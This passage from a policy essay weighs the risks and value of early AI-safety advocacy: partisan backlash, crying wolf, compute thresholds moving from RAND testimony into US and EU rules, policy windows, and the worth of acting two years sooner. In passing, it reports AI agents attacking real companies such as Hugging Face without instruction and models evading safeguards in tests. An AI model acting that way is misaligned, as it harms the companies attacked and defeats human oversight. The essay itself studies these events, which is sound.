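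Representative Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, blames Trump more than Biden. He told NOTUS that Trump's decision to take a "hands-off approach" at the start of his term had set back Congress, where the two parties had been working together on AI. In NOTUS's survey, fewer than 15% of Republicans were broadly critical of AI and fewer than 15% of Democrats were broadly positive. But those figures cover views on everything from data centres to copyright, and the parties are much less divided over the risk of losing control of AI.

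Republicans were never united against AI rules. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes the conservative revolt behind the Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025 against a ten-year ban on state AI rules.

Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected that the ban would undo a law her state had just passed to protect children. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other governors wrote to congressional leaders to oppose it. Senator Ted Cruz negotiated a five-year compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn, but it collapsed after the populist broadcaster Steve Bannon and others complained to her office.

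These conservatives had their own reasons, so advocates did not have to convert them to a Democratic cause. Some worried about children or states' rights, while others believed that God had made people in his image and that it was wrong to build something that would supersede them. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, told Woolf that building a machine greater than the human mind is one of the most "blasphemous" things anyone could attempt. When the White House again pressed Congress to override state AI laws, an opponent of the plan told the Daily Herald that Trump's own base was "not for this".

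The best test of the backlash theory came in 2026, when a Republican government faced a more obvious danger. Fortune (2026) reports that after Mythos, officials considered the kind of oversight they had previously rejected. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Biden's AI Safety Institute under a new name, agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate some models before release. Trump's order of 2 June made further testing voluntary. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), some people had wanted to make it compulsory, but David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, prevented this and got the testing period cut to 30 days.

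The White House was still anxious not to look like a regulator. "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", it announced, according to Newsday. But the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes a separate memorandum that required rigorous testing of military and intelligence systems. The Week's *AI* reports that Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, and Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden on it, jointly argued that AI safety should not be a partisan issue.

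Party rivalry probably helped end Biden's reporting rules, and the country had no equivalent for more than a year. But it did not make Republicans permanently hostile to testing AI. The new administration renamed the institute but kept it, and Republicans later joined Democrats in sponsoring bills on kill switches and dangerous models.

### Crying wolf

In June 2023, soon after the extinction statement, some people who shared the concern about AI worried that they had succeeded too soon. They thought AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away, but press coverage made the danger seem very urgent. If 2028 came and everyone was still alive, the politicians who had spoken up might look silly. People would remember the warnings the way they remember *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book about the exhaustion of natural resources, and leaders would have stopped listening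 by the time the real danger arrived.

Simple arithmetic shows why dates matter. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 20% chance that an adviser is right about AI. If the adviser is right, there is a 50% chance of a visible catastrophe within five years, and if not, there will be none. After five quiet years, the minister should put the chance that the adviser is right at

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11%.

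If the adviser had predicted only a 10% chance of catastrophe in that time, the figure would be about 18%. The minister has good reason to lower the figure in both cases, but by much more after the more urgent forecast.

Some people replied in 2023 that nobody would feel deceived, because AI would keep improving and the subject would seem more important every year. Others thought that if AI was impressive but harmless, people would enjoy the benefits and conclude that the pessimists had nearly deprived them of something wonderful.

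Three years later, the optimists look closer to the truth. Governments lost interest by early 2025, much sooner than the pessimists feared, but more because of new leaders and international competition than because a prediction had failed. The 2023 extinction statement gave no date, so nothing had disproved it. When AI agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, people who had warned about losing control of AI gained credibility.

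The concern has become more serious since then, because recent warnings are more specific. Coxon's mentioned the end of the decade, and Hinton gave Congress about a year. Both statements leave room for doubt, but newspapers and opponents may treat them as firm predictions. A warning that works can also lose credibility, because if governments pass strict rules and no disaster follows, many people will say the rules were unnecessary, as some did after programmers fixed the Y2K bug.

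### Bad rules and powerful companies

Lawmakers who regulate AI early have to choose what to measure before anyone knows what matters most. The EU, for example, set a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability each year, then after three years a model just below the threshold could match one that would originally have needed 8 × 10²⁵ calculations, and the same rule would let through far more dangerous systems. The EU partly avoided this problem by allowing the Commission to change the threshold, but a legislature that writes a number into law without giving anyone the power to adjust it may take years to correct it.

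Early rules can also be fragile. Trump cancelled Biden's rules with a signature, and the Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms, according to Pillsbury (2026). A weak rule does more lasting damage when it blocks better ones. In June 2026, members of both parties circulated a draft law to set up a federal framework for AI and temporarily override some state laws. If the federal rules were weaker than those of California or New York, advocates who had campaigned for national regulation could end up with less protection than before.

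Critics have suspected from the start that AI companies would benefit from the rules their leaders asked for. On the day of the 2023 extinction statement, the philosopher Seth Lazar, the AI educator Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan published a reply, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They argued that history's greatest technological dangers have come from people who used technology to gather power and wealth. They also argued that the industry leaders who signed the statement were well placed to do this, and had proposed rules that would strengthen their position.

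Regulation tends to favour large companies. A $10 million safety audit costs 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but 20% for one that takes in $50 million. Thresholds based on computing power reduce the problem, because most small developers fall below them.

The industry's spending is evidence against the idea that it wants strict rules. Woolf reports that in August 2025, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others pledged $200 million to two political funds that would target politicians sceptical of AI. Companies rarely spend that much to defeat something that would help them. They may still welcome weak rules that reassure the public, especially if those rules prevent states from passing stronger ones.

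### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Lazar and two colleagues also argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. If the signatories thought the danger was further off, more urgent harms, such as inequality and the abuse of AI by governments and companies, should come first. The critics added that nobody should trust society to handle future AI if it will not do the hard work of dealing with the AI it has.

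This argument was stronger in 2023 than it is in 2026. The critics thought dangerous AI would require a scientific advance that nobody could foresee, but since then AI agents have attacked real companies without being told to. Their claim that people misusing AI would cause great harm before any rogue machine did is still plausible. The dilemma also leaves out the middle position that there is a modest chance of disaster within a few years, and that governments should prepare for it while they deal with present harms.

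Experiments give some evidence that the public can worry about both future catastrophe and current harms from AI. Hoes and Gilardi found that people who read stories about existential risk from AI became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). The review also notes that funding, expertise and regulators' attention could still shift, even if individual opinions do not. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that influential policy agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

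The record in Congress suggests that concern about extreme risk has not drawn attention away from other harms. Congress legislated on AI-generated intimate images but not on the most capable models, and the G7's ministers concentrated on harm to children. Most present harms also remained unregulated, so they may not have received enough attention, but a preoccupation with extinction is unlikely to be the reason.

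Another version of the criticism holds that frightening talk helps companies raise money. The investor Roger McNamee told Woolf that companies began talking about the probability of doom because they needed to raise trillions of dollars and had to make their product seem revolutionary. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for why worry and investment rose together. In its account, ChatGPT made people more interested in investing in AI, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about existential risk.

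### How advocates can reduce the harm

A warning is most likely to encourage a race when the listener can build advanced AI, fears a rival and has not yet realised how powerful the technology could be. Advocates can lower this risk by explaining that winning would not help a country that cannot control what it has built, and by pairing the warning with a proposal for checking on the rival. They should also be very careful about claiming that a rival is racing. Starting or funding another AI company is even riskier, because it adds a competitor whatever its founders intend.

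A safety measure is more likely to provoke partisan backlash when one party imposes it by executive order and combines it with the party's other causes. A separate bill with sponsors from both parties carries less of that risk and is harder for the next president to undo, but it is also much harder to pass and so takes longer. Biden's 2023 executive order may have been the only measure available at the time, but he could have put its reporting rules in a separate order.

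Advocates who give ranges instead of single dates will lose less credibility if nothing happens soon. They can also predict smaller events that people can check, such as models evading their safeguards in tests, and say in advance what would make them less worried, although warnings with this much detail are harder to fit into a headline.

Laws are most likely to lock in mistakes when they are detailed, override other laws and are hard to amend. Incident reports, independent testing and whistleblower protection are safer to ask for early because they give regulators information for writing better rules later. Many of these measures would also help with present harms, which gives advocates a reason to work with critics like Lazar and his colleagues, who called for institutions that deal with existing risks and prepare society for new ones.

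Reducing one of these harms can increase another. Many Republicans told NOTUS that they want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, and Representative Andy Barr called AI "a China issue". An advocate who describes AI safety as a way to beat China may win Republican votes for testing, but those Republicans may then also vote to speed up the AI race.

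## How much difference has early advocacy made?

By late 2026, far more lawmakers were worried about extreme risk from AI than in 2022. At least four things could have caused this: AI models had become much more capable, AI agents had attacked real companies, insiders such as Jacob Coxon had quit and spoken out, and advocates had spent years making their case. Isolating the advocates' contribution would require knowing what would have happened if they had said nothing.

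The shares attributed to the four causes need not add up to 100%. If a senator acts only when she has seen an accident and somebody has explained why it matters, removing either one would stop her from acting, so each accounts for her whole decision. The causes also affect one another, since early advocates had influenced the founders of the companies that built the models and employed Coxon.

Indirect evidence can still narrow the possibilities. It includes what happened just before each rise in attention, who was advising the government, and whose proposals the government adopted.

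### What came just before each rise in attention?

Governments have usually acted after new AI abilities appeared. AlphaGo's victory preceded China's AI plan, and ChatGPT preceded the summit and the executive order of 2023. In spring 2026 the White House considered requiring companies to get government approval before releasing new models. Encode, a group that campaigns on AI policy, notes that news of the proposal came as officials were meeting technology companies about Mythos and similar models. Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to Trump, compared the idea to the approval of new drugs.

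Advocates had a smaller visible effect. In April 2023, a few weeks after the open letter calling for a pause in AI training, Senator Mike Rounds asked three witnesses at a Senate hearing what they thought of it. Defense Daily reports that all three considered a pause neither practicable nor advisable militarily.

However, timing can be misleading. Bernie Sanders announced his bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios. The release is unlikely to have caused the bill, because the bill's plan for a new federal department would have taken more than a day to prepare. Coxon's warning cannot have caused the bill either, because he published the warning five days after the announcement. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to a frightening new story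 about the industry "nearly every day", which suggests that concern had built up gradually.

Judging causes by timing also tends to favour sudden events over slow persuasion. If an adviser spends three years explaining AI to a minister and the minister acts a week after a cyberattack, the cyberattack gets the credit. A rise in concern without an obvious trigger is therefore better evidence that advocacy worked. ControlAI recruited many of its British supporters in 2025, while the British and American governments were losing interest in AI safety. But AI was visibly improving at the time, and ControlAI's own staff say this helped.

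Comparing countries would be a better test. News of a new model reaches most governments at about the same time, so it cannot easily explain why lawmakers in one country become more worried than lawmakers in another. Suppose the share of worried lawmakers rises from 2% to 12% in a country with a campaign, and from 2% to 6% in a similar country without one. News could account for the four points that both countries gained, which leaves six for the campaign. But campaigners tend to choose countries where they expect people to listen, so a real comparison would probably overstate their effect.

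### Who was in the room?

People with ties to work on AI risk had joined the White House well before ChatGPT's release. Jason Matheny, who founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), held senior posts under Biden from March 2021 to June 2022 and hired Ben Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that nearly all of CSET's money then came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funded work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021. The foundation's main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic.

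Senator Ted Cruz has argued that large AI companies used such appointments to influence policy from inside government. Buchanan replied that he followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The Washington Examiner itself notes that donors often support people who already agree with them.

Buchanan's best-known achievement was helping to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. He says he has always worked both to keep the United States ahead of China and to make AI safe. Early funding helped put people who understood AI into government, but it did not guarantee that they would spend most of their time on loss of control.

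Opponents of regulation have also had access to government. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that David Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg played a key role in persuading Trump not to sign an order on AI in May 2026. The order he signed in June made testing voluntary. A few conversations with the president seem to have had more effect that month than years of briefing less powerful people.

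### Whose proposals did governments adopt?

The content of laws can provide more specific evidence than timing or access, because researchers may be able to trace a distinctive idea from one document to the next. The best example in AI policy is the threshold for training compute, the computing power used to train a model. Such a threshold applies special rules to any model whose training used more than a certain number of calculations.

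*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) explains why policymakers like to use training compute as a measure. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and they cannot reduce it much without making the model worse. The largest training runs cost many millions of dollars, so a high threshold does not affect small companies and universities. But compute is only a rough guide to danger, since a small model trained on biological data might be more harmful than a large chatbot.

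Matheny testified at the April 2023 hearing where Rounds asked about a pause. By then he ran RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government. In his written testimony, *Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) suggested using the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry, to make companies report very large training runs. His example was a run of more than 10²⁷ bit operations, which are smaller than the operations that later laws count. If one operation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit operations, his threshold equals about 6 × 10²⁵ of the larger operations.

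Companies were making similar suggestions. That May, OpenAI's leaders proposed that governance of superintelligence start with a threshold based on capability or on resources such as compute. Microsoft said a few days later that a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today".

The computing threshold in Biden's order had appeared earlier in testimony by another RAND researcher. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) told a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023 that developers should have to protect models from theft if training them took more than 10²⁶ operations. He also wanted independent safety assessments, which could lead to a model being held back until its developer fixed the problems. Biden signed the order 41 days later. It relied on the Defense Production Act, as Matheny had suggested.

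| Date | Text | Training operations | What happens above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Matheny's testimony | 10²⁷ bit operations | Companies report the training run |
| September 2023 | Alstott's testimony | 10²⁶ | Companies protect the model from theft |
| October 2023 | Biden's executive order | 10²⁶ | Companies report training and share safety test results |
| June 2024 | EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Companies assess and reduce systemic risks |
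| September 2026 | US bill to ban superintelligence | 10²⁵ | Nobody may train the model until a new department has set safety rules |

Cruz thought RAND's influence went even further. In a letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he claimed that Biden's order included all six of Alstott's recommendations. Cruz was attacking the order, which he saw as part of a plan to censor Americans, so he had a reason to make RAND look powerful. RAND's ideas seem to have reached the order, but Cruz overstated the match, because the order left out the strictest part, which would have let officials hold back an unsafe model.

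The matching number is weaker evidence than it first appears. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4's training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. An official who wanted a round number slightly above every existing model would naturally have chosen 10²⁶. Suppose an official who copied Alstott was certain to choose 10²⁶, while one who had never heard of him had a 50% chance of doing so. Someone who began by thinking copying was as likely as not should then put its probability at

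0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 67%.

Alstott and Matheny had both worked in the White House, and the order uses the Defense Production Act. Both facts make copying more likely. *Data-Centric AI Governance*, a 2024 critique of rules based on models, calls the threshold arbitrary, partly because developers keep finding ways to train good models with less compute.

### From reporting to a ban

The EU chose a lower threshold because it wanted to regulate models that already existed. Its negotiators may first have considered a threshold above 10²⁶, but they agreed on 10²⁵ in December 2023. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than it expected. He wrote in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024)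 that few American companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, but many had spent more than $10 million.

A 2024 California bill used the same threshold as Biden's order, 10²⁶ operations, but the governor vetoed it. After the order ended, a 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, also defined advanced AI as any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Congress Docket.

Meanwhile, researchers were proposing stricter uses for thresholds. In 2023 Andrea Miotti, who later led ControlAI's campaign, and Akash Wasil proposed a moratorium on models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), as revised after Trump cancelled Biden's order, suggests registering training runs above 10²⁵ and stopping those above 10²⁷. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them would ban training above limits ranging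 from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, and one of these limits is 10²⁵, the number that later appeared in the US bill.

Researchers had helped give lawmakers compute as a measure, and by 2025 researchers were using the resulting rules to argue for stricter limits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues for the ability to pause AI worldwide, cites the EU act and Biden's order as reasons to base limits on compute. The sponsors of the 2026 bill could have taken the 10²⁵ figure from the EU, a research paper or a campaigner. Sanders and Casar's own summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, does not mention the number.

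A tenth of Biden's threshold sounds much stricter, but training methods had improved in the meantime. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research suggesting that better methods have the same effect as doubling the compute every nine months. Over the 35 months between the order and the bill, that would multiply what a given amount of compute can achieve by

2^(35/9) ≈ 15.

A model trained with 10²⁵ operations in September 2026 would then be about as capable as one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ in October 2023, so the two thresholds corresponded to fairly similar levels of ability. The bill is stricter mainly because it would stop developers from training such models. It would also let the head of the new department adjust the threshold every year, according to The Standard.

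Other parts of the bill may be better evidence of its origins than the number. Both it and the British bill that ControlAI wrote, which MPs saw the same month, would ban superintelligence, restrict systems that could help people build it, and commit the government to seeking a worldwide ban. Two legislatures are unlikely to have chosen this combination independently, so advocates probably influenced both bills, though getting an idea into a bill is easier than getting it into law.

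Advocates and policy researchers deserve a good deal of credit for the form of early AI rules, but less for the decision to have rules at all. RAND had draft compute thresholds before governments acted, but so did OpenAI and Microsoft, and officials looking for something easy to measure might have thought of compute themselves.

### Ready when the window opens

The political scientist John Kingdon developed a theory to explain why a proposal can go nowhere for years and then become law within weeks. He described three "streams" that usually develop separately. People notice problems, specialists work on proposals, and elections and shifts in public opinion change political priorities. Sometimes all three come together in a "policy window", and someone who has a proposal ready can present it as a solution to the problem people are worried about. These windows are brief and hard to predict.

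The compute threshold fits this account well. ChatGPT made powerful AI a problem that politicians could not ignore, RAND and others had a proposal, and Biden was willing to act. In Europe, negotiators were already working on the AI Act, so they could add rules for general-purpose models without drafting a new law. The American window closed when Trump took office. In September 2026 Congress had a visible problem and several proposals, but the president and the Speaker opposed quick action.

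The Patriot Act is a well-known example of proposals prepared before a crisis becoming law soon after it. Investigators had wanted broader surveillance powers before the attacks of 11 September 2001 but lacked the political support to get them. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, by the pseudonymous blogger gabsherm, describes how Congress passed the act less than seven weeks after the attacks, and how the earlier proposals formed its core.

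Suppose a window stays open for three months, and drafting a law and getting experts to agree on it takes nine. A group that starts when the crisis begins will miss the window by six months, while a group that finished its draft a year earlier can use all three months to win votes. Preparation shortens L in the timing condition.

Even when text is prepared in advance, it can take years to become law. An American commission published more than 80 recommendations on cybersecurity in 2020, nine months before the public learned of SolarWinds, a major hack of companies and government agencies. A law requiring companies to report cyberattacks drew heavily on those recommendations but did not pass until 2022. gabsherm also acknowledges that the main texts in these examples came from inside government. Policymakers may not read a draft from an outside group, even an excellent one.

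A crisis can also get bad proposals adopted, so preparing good ones early is partly a defence against bad ones that others have prepared. The Patriot Act became a symbol of rushed lawmaking because it expanded surveillance so much with so little debate. The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* warns that a backlash against AI could produce poorly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

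Some evidence suggests that prepared policies can survive a government hostile to them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that Trump's June order, Executive Order 14409, included some tasks similar to those in the order he had cancelled. His officials therefore had some earlier work to draw on when responding to Mythos.

Some preparation is useful even if no policy window opens. Whittlestone recommends policies that also serve other goals, such as helping governments monitor what AI can do, as well as blueprints for regulation that is politically impossible for now. She warns advocates not to pretend that a safety measure serves some other purpose. In the congressional testimony *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) urged the US government to plan in advance what it would do if people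 lost control of an AI system.

### What are two years worth?

With some assumptions, we can use the timing condition to estimate the value of faster action. Suppose that without any advocacy, governments become aware at the start of 2026 (N = 2026) and need five years to bring an effective measure into force (L = 5), so they finish at the start of 2031. Nobody knows the last useful date, W, so we assume it is equally likely to fall at any time between the start of 2028 and the start of 2038.

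The measure is in time if W comes after the start of 2031. The probability is

(2038 − 2031) / 10 = 0.7.

If advocates save two years, by convincing governments earlier or preparing the law in advance, the measure comes into force in 2029 instead. The probability rises to

(2038 − 2029) / 10 = 0.9.

The two years raise the chance of acting in time by 20 percentage points. If governments would have finished before 2028 anyway, there is no gain, because the measure was already certain to be in time.

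Even a measure that arrives in time may only partly reduce the risk of a disaster. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% without the measure and 6% if it arrives in time. If advocacy raises the chance of it arriving in time by 20 percentage points, it reduces the risk of catastrophe by 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 percentage points. That would be an enormous achievement for a small campaign, but it is much smaller than the 20-point gain in the chance of timely action. If the law is badly designed, the benefit could be zero or negative.

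All these numbers are invented. They also depend on the assumption that advocates saved the two years, but better AI models or a frightening accident might have saved the same time.

### How the answer depends on forecasts

Forecasters disagree about when advanced AI will arrive, so they should disagree about W too. Researchers at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, expect advanced AI much earlier than most experts do. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead expected an "automated coder" around the end of this decade. An automated coder is an AI that could take over all the programming at a leading AI company.

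The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, their median date was 2050. A separate group of superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, gave 2047.

The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A company could automate all its programming years before AI could replace the best lawyers, teachers and managers. The different definitions therefore explain part of the gap between the two forecasts, but probably not all of it. The AI Futures researchers think automated programming would greatly speed up the rest of AI research, while many experts expect slower progress. The Forecasting Research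 Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Neither group was predicting W, which could come before or after either milestone. The table shows what finishing two years earlier because of advocacy would mean for different ranges of W. As before, governments finish in 2031 without advocates and in 2029 with them.

| W is equally likely to be at any time in | Chance of acting in time without advocacy | With two years saved | Gain |
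|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2029 | 0% | 0% | none |
| 2027–2033 | 33% | 67% | 33 points |
| 2028–2038 | 70% | 90% | 20 points |
| 2045–2055 | 100% | 100% | none |

The second row is roughly what someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's dates might believe, and the last is closer to the view of the institute's median expert. Saving two years helps most when the deadline is close but not too close. If W comes before 2029, advocates would need to save more than two years or find a measure that takes less time.

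Early advocacy can be useful even if advanced AI is decades away. If AI regulation took 25 years, less time than binding limits on carbon emissions took, governments that became aware in 2026 would finish in 2051. If W is between 2045 and 2055, saving two years would then raise the chance of acting in time from 40% to 60%. Someone who expects advanced AI around 2050 can therefore dismiss advocacy in 2026 as unnecessary only if they also expect governments to act fairly quickly.

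With a five-year lag, someone who considers 2027–2033 and 2045–2055 equally likely for W should expect a gain of about 17 percentage points, half the gain under the earlier range. Advocates could therefore do a lot of good even if they are quite likely to be wrong about how soon advanced AI will arrive.
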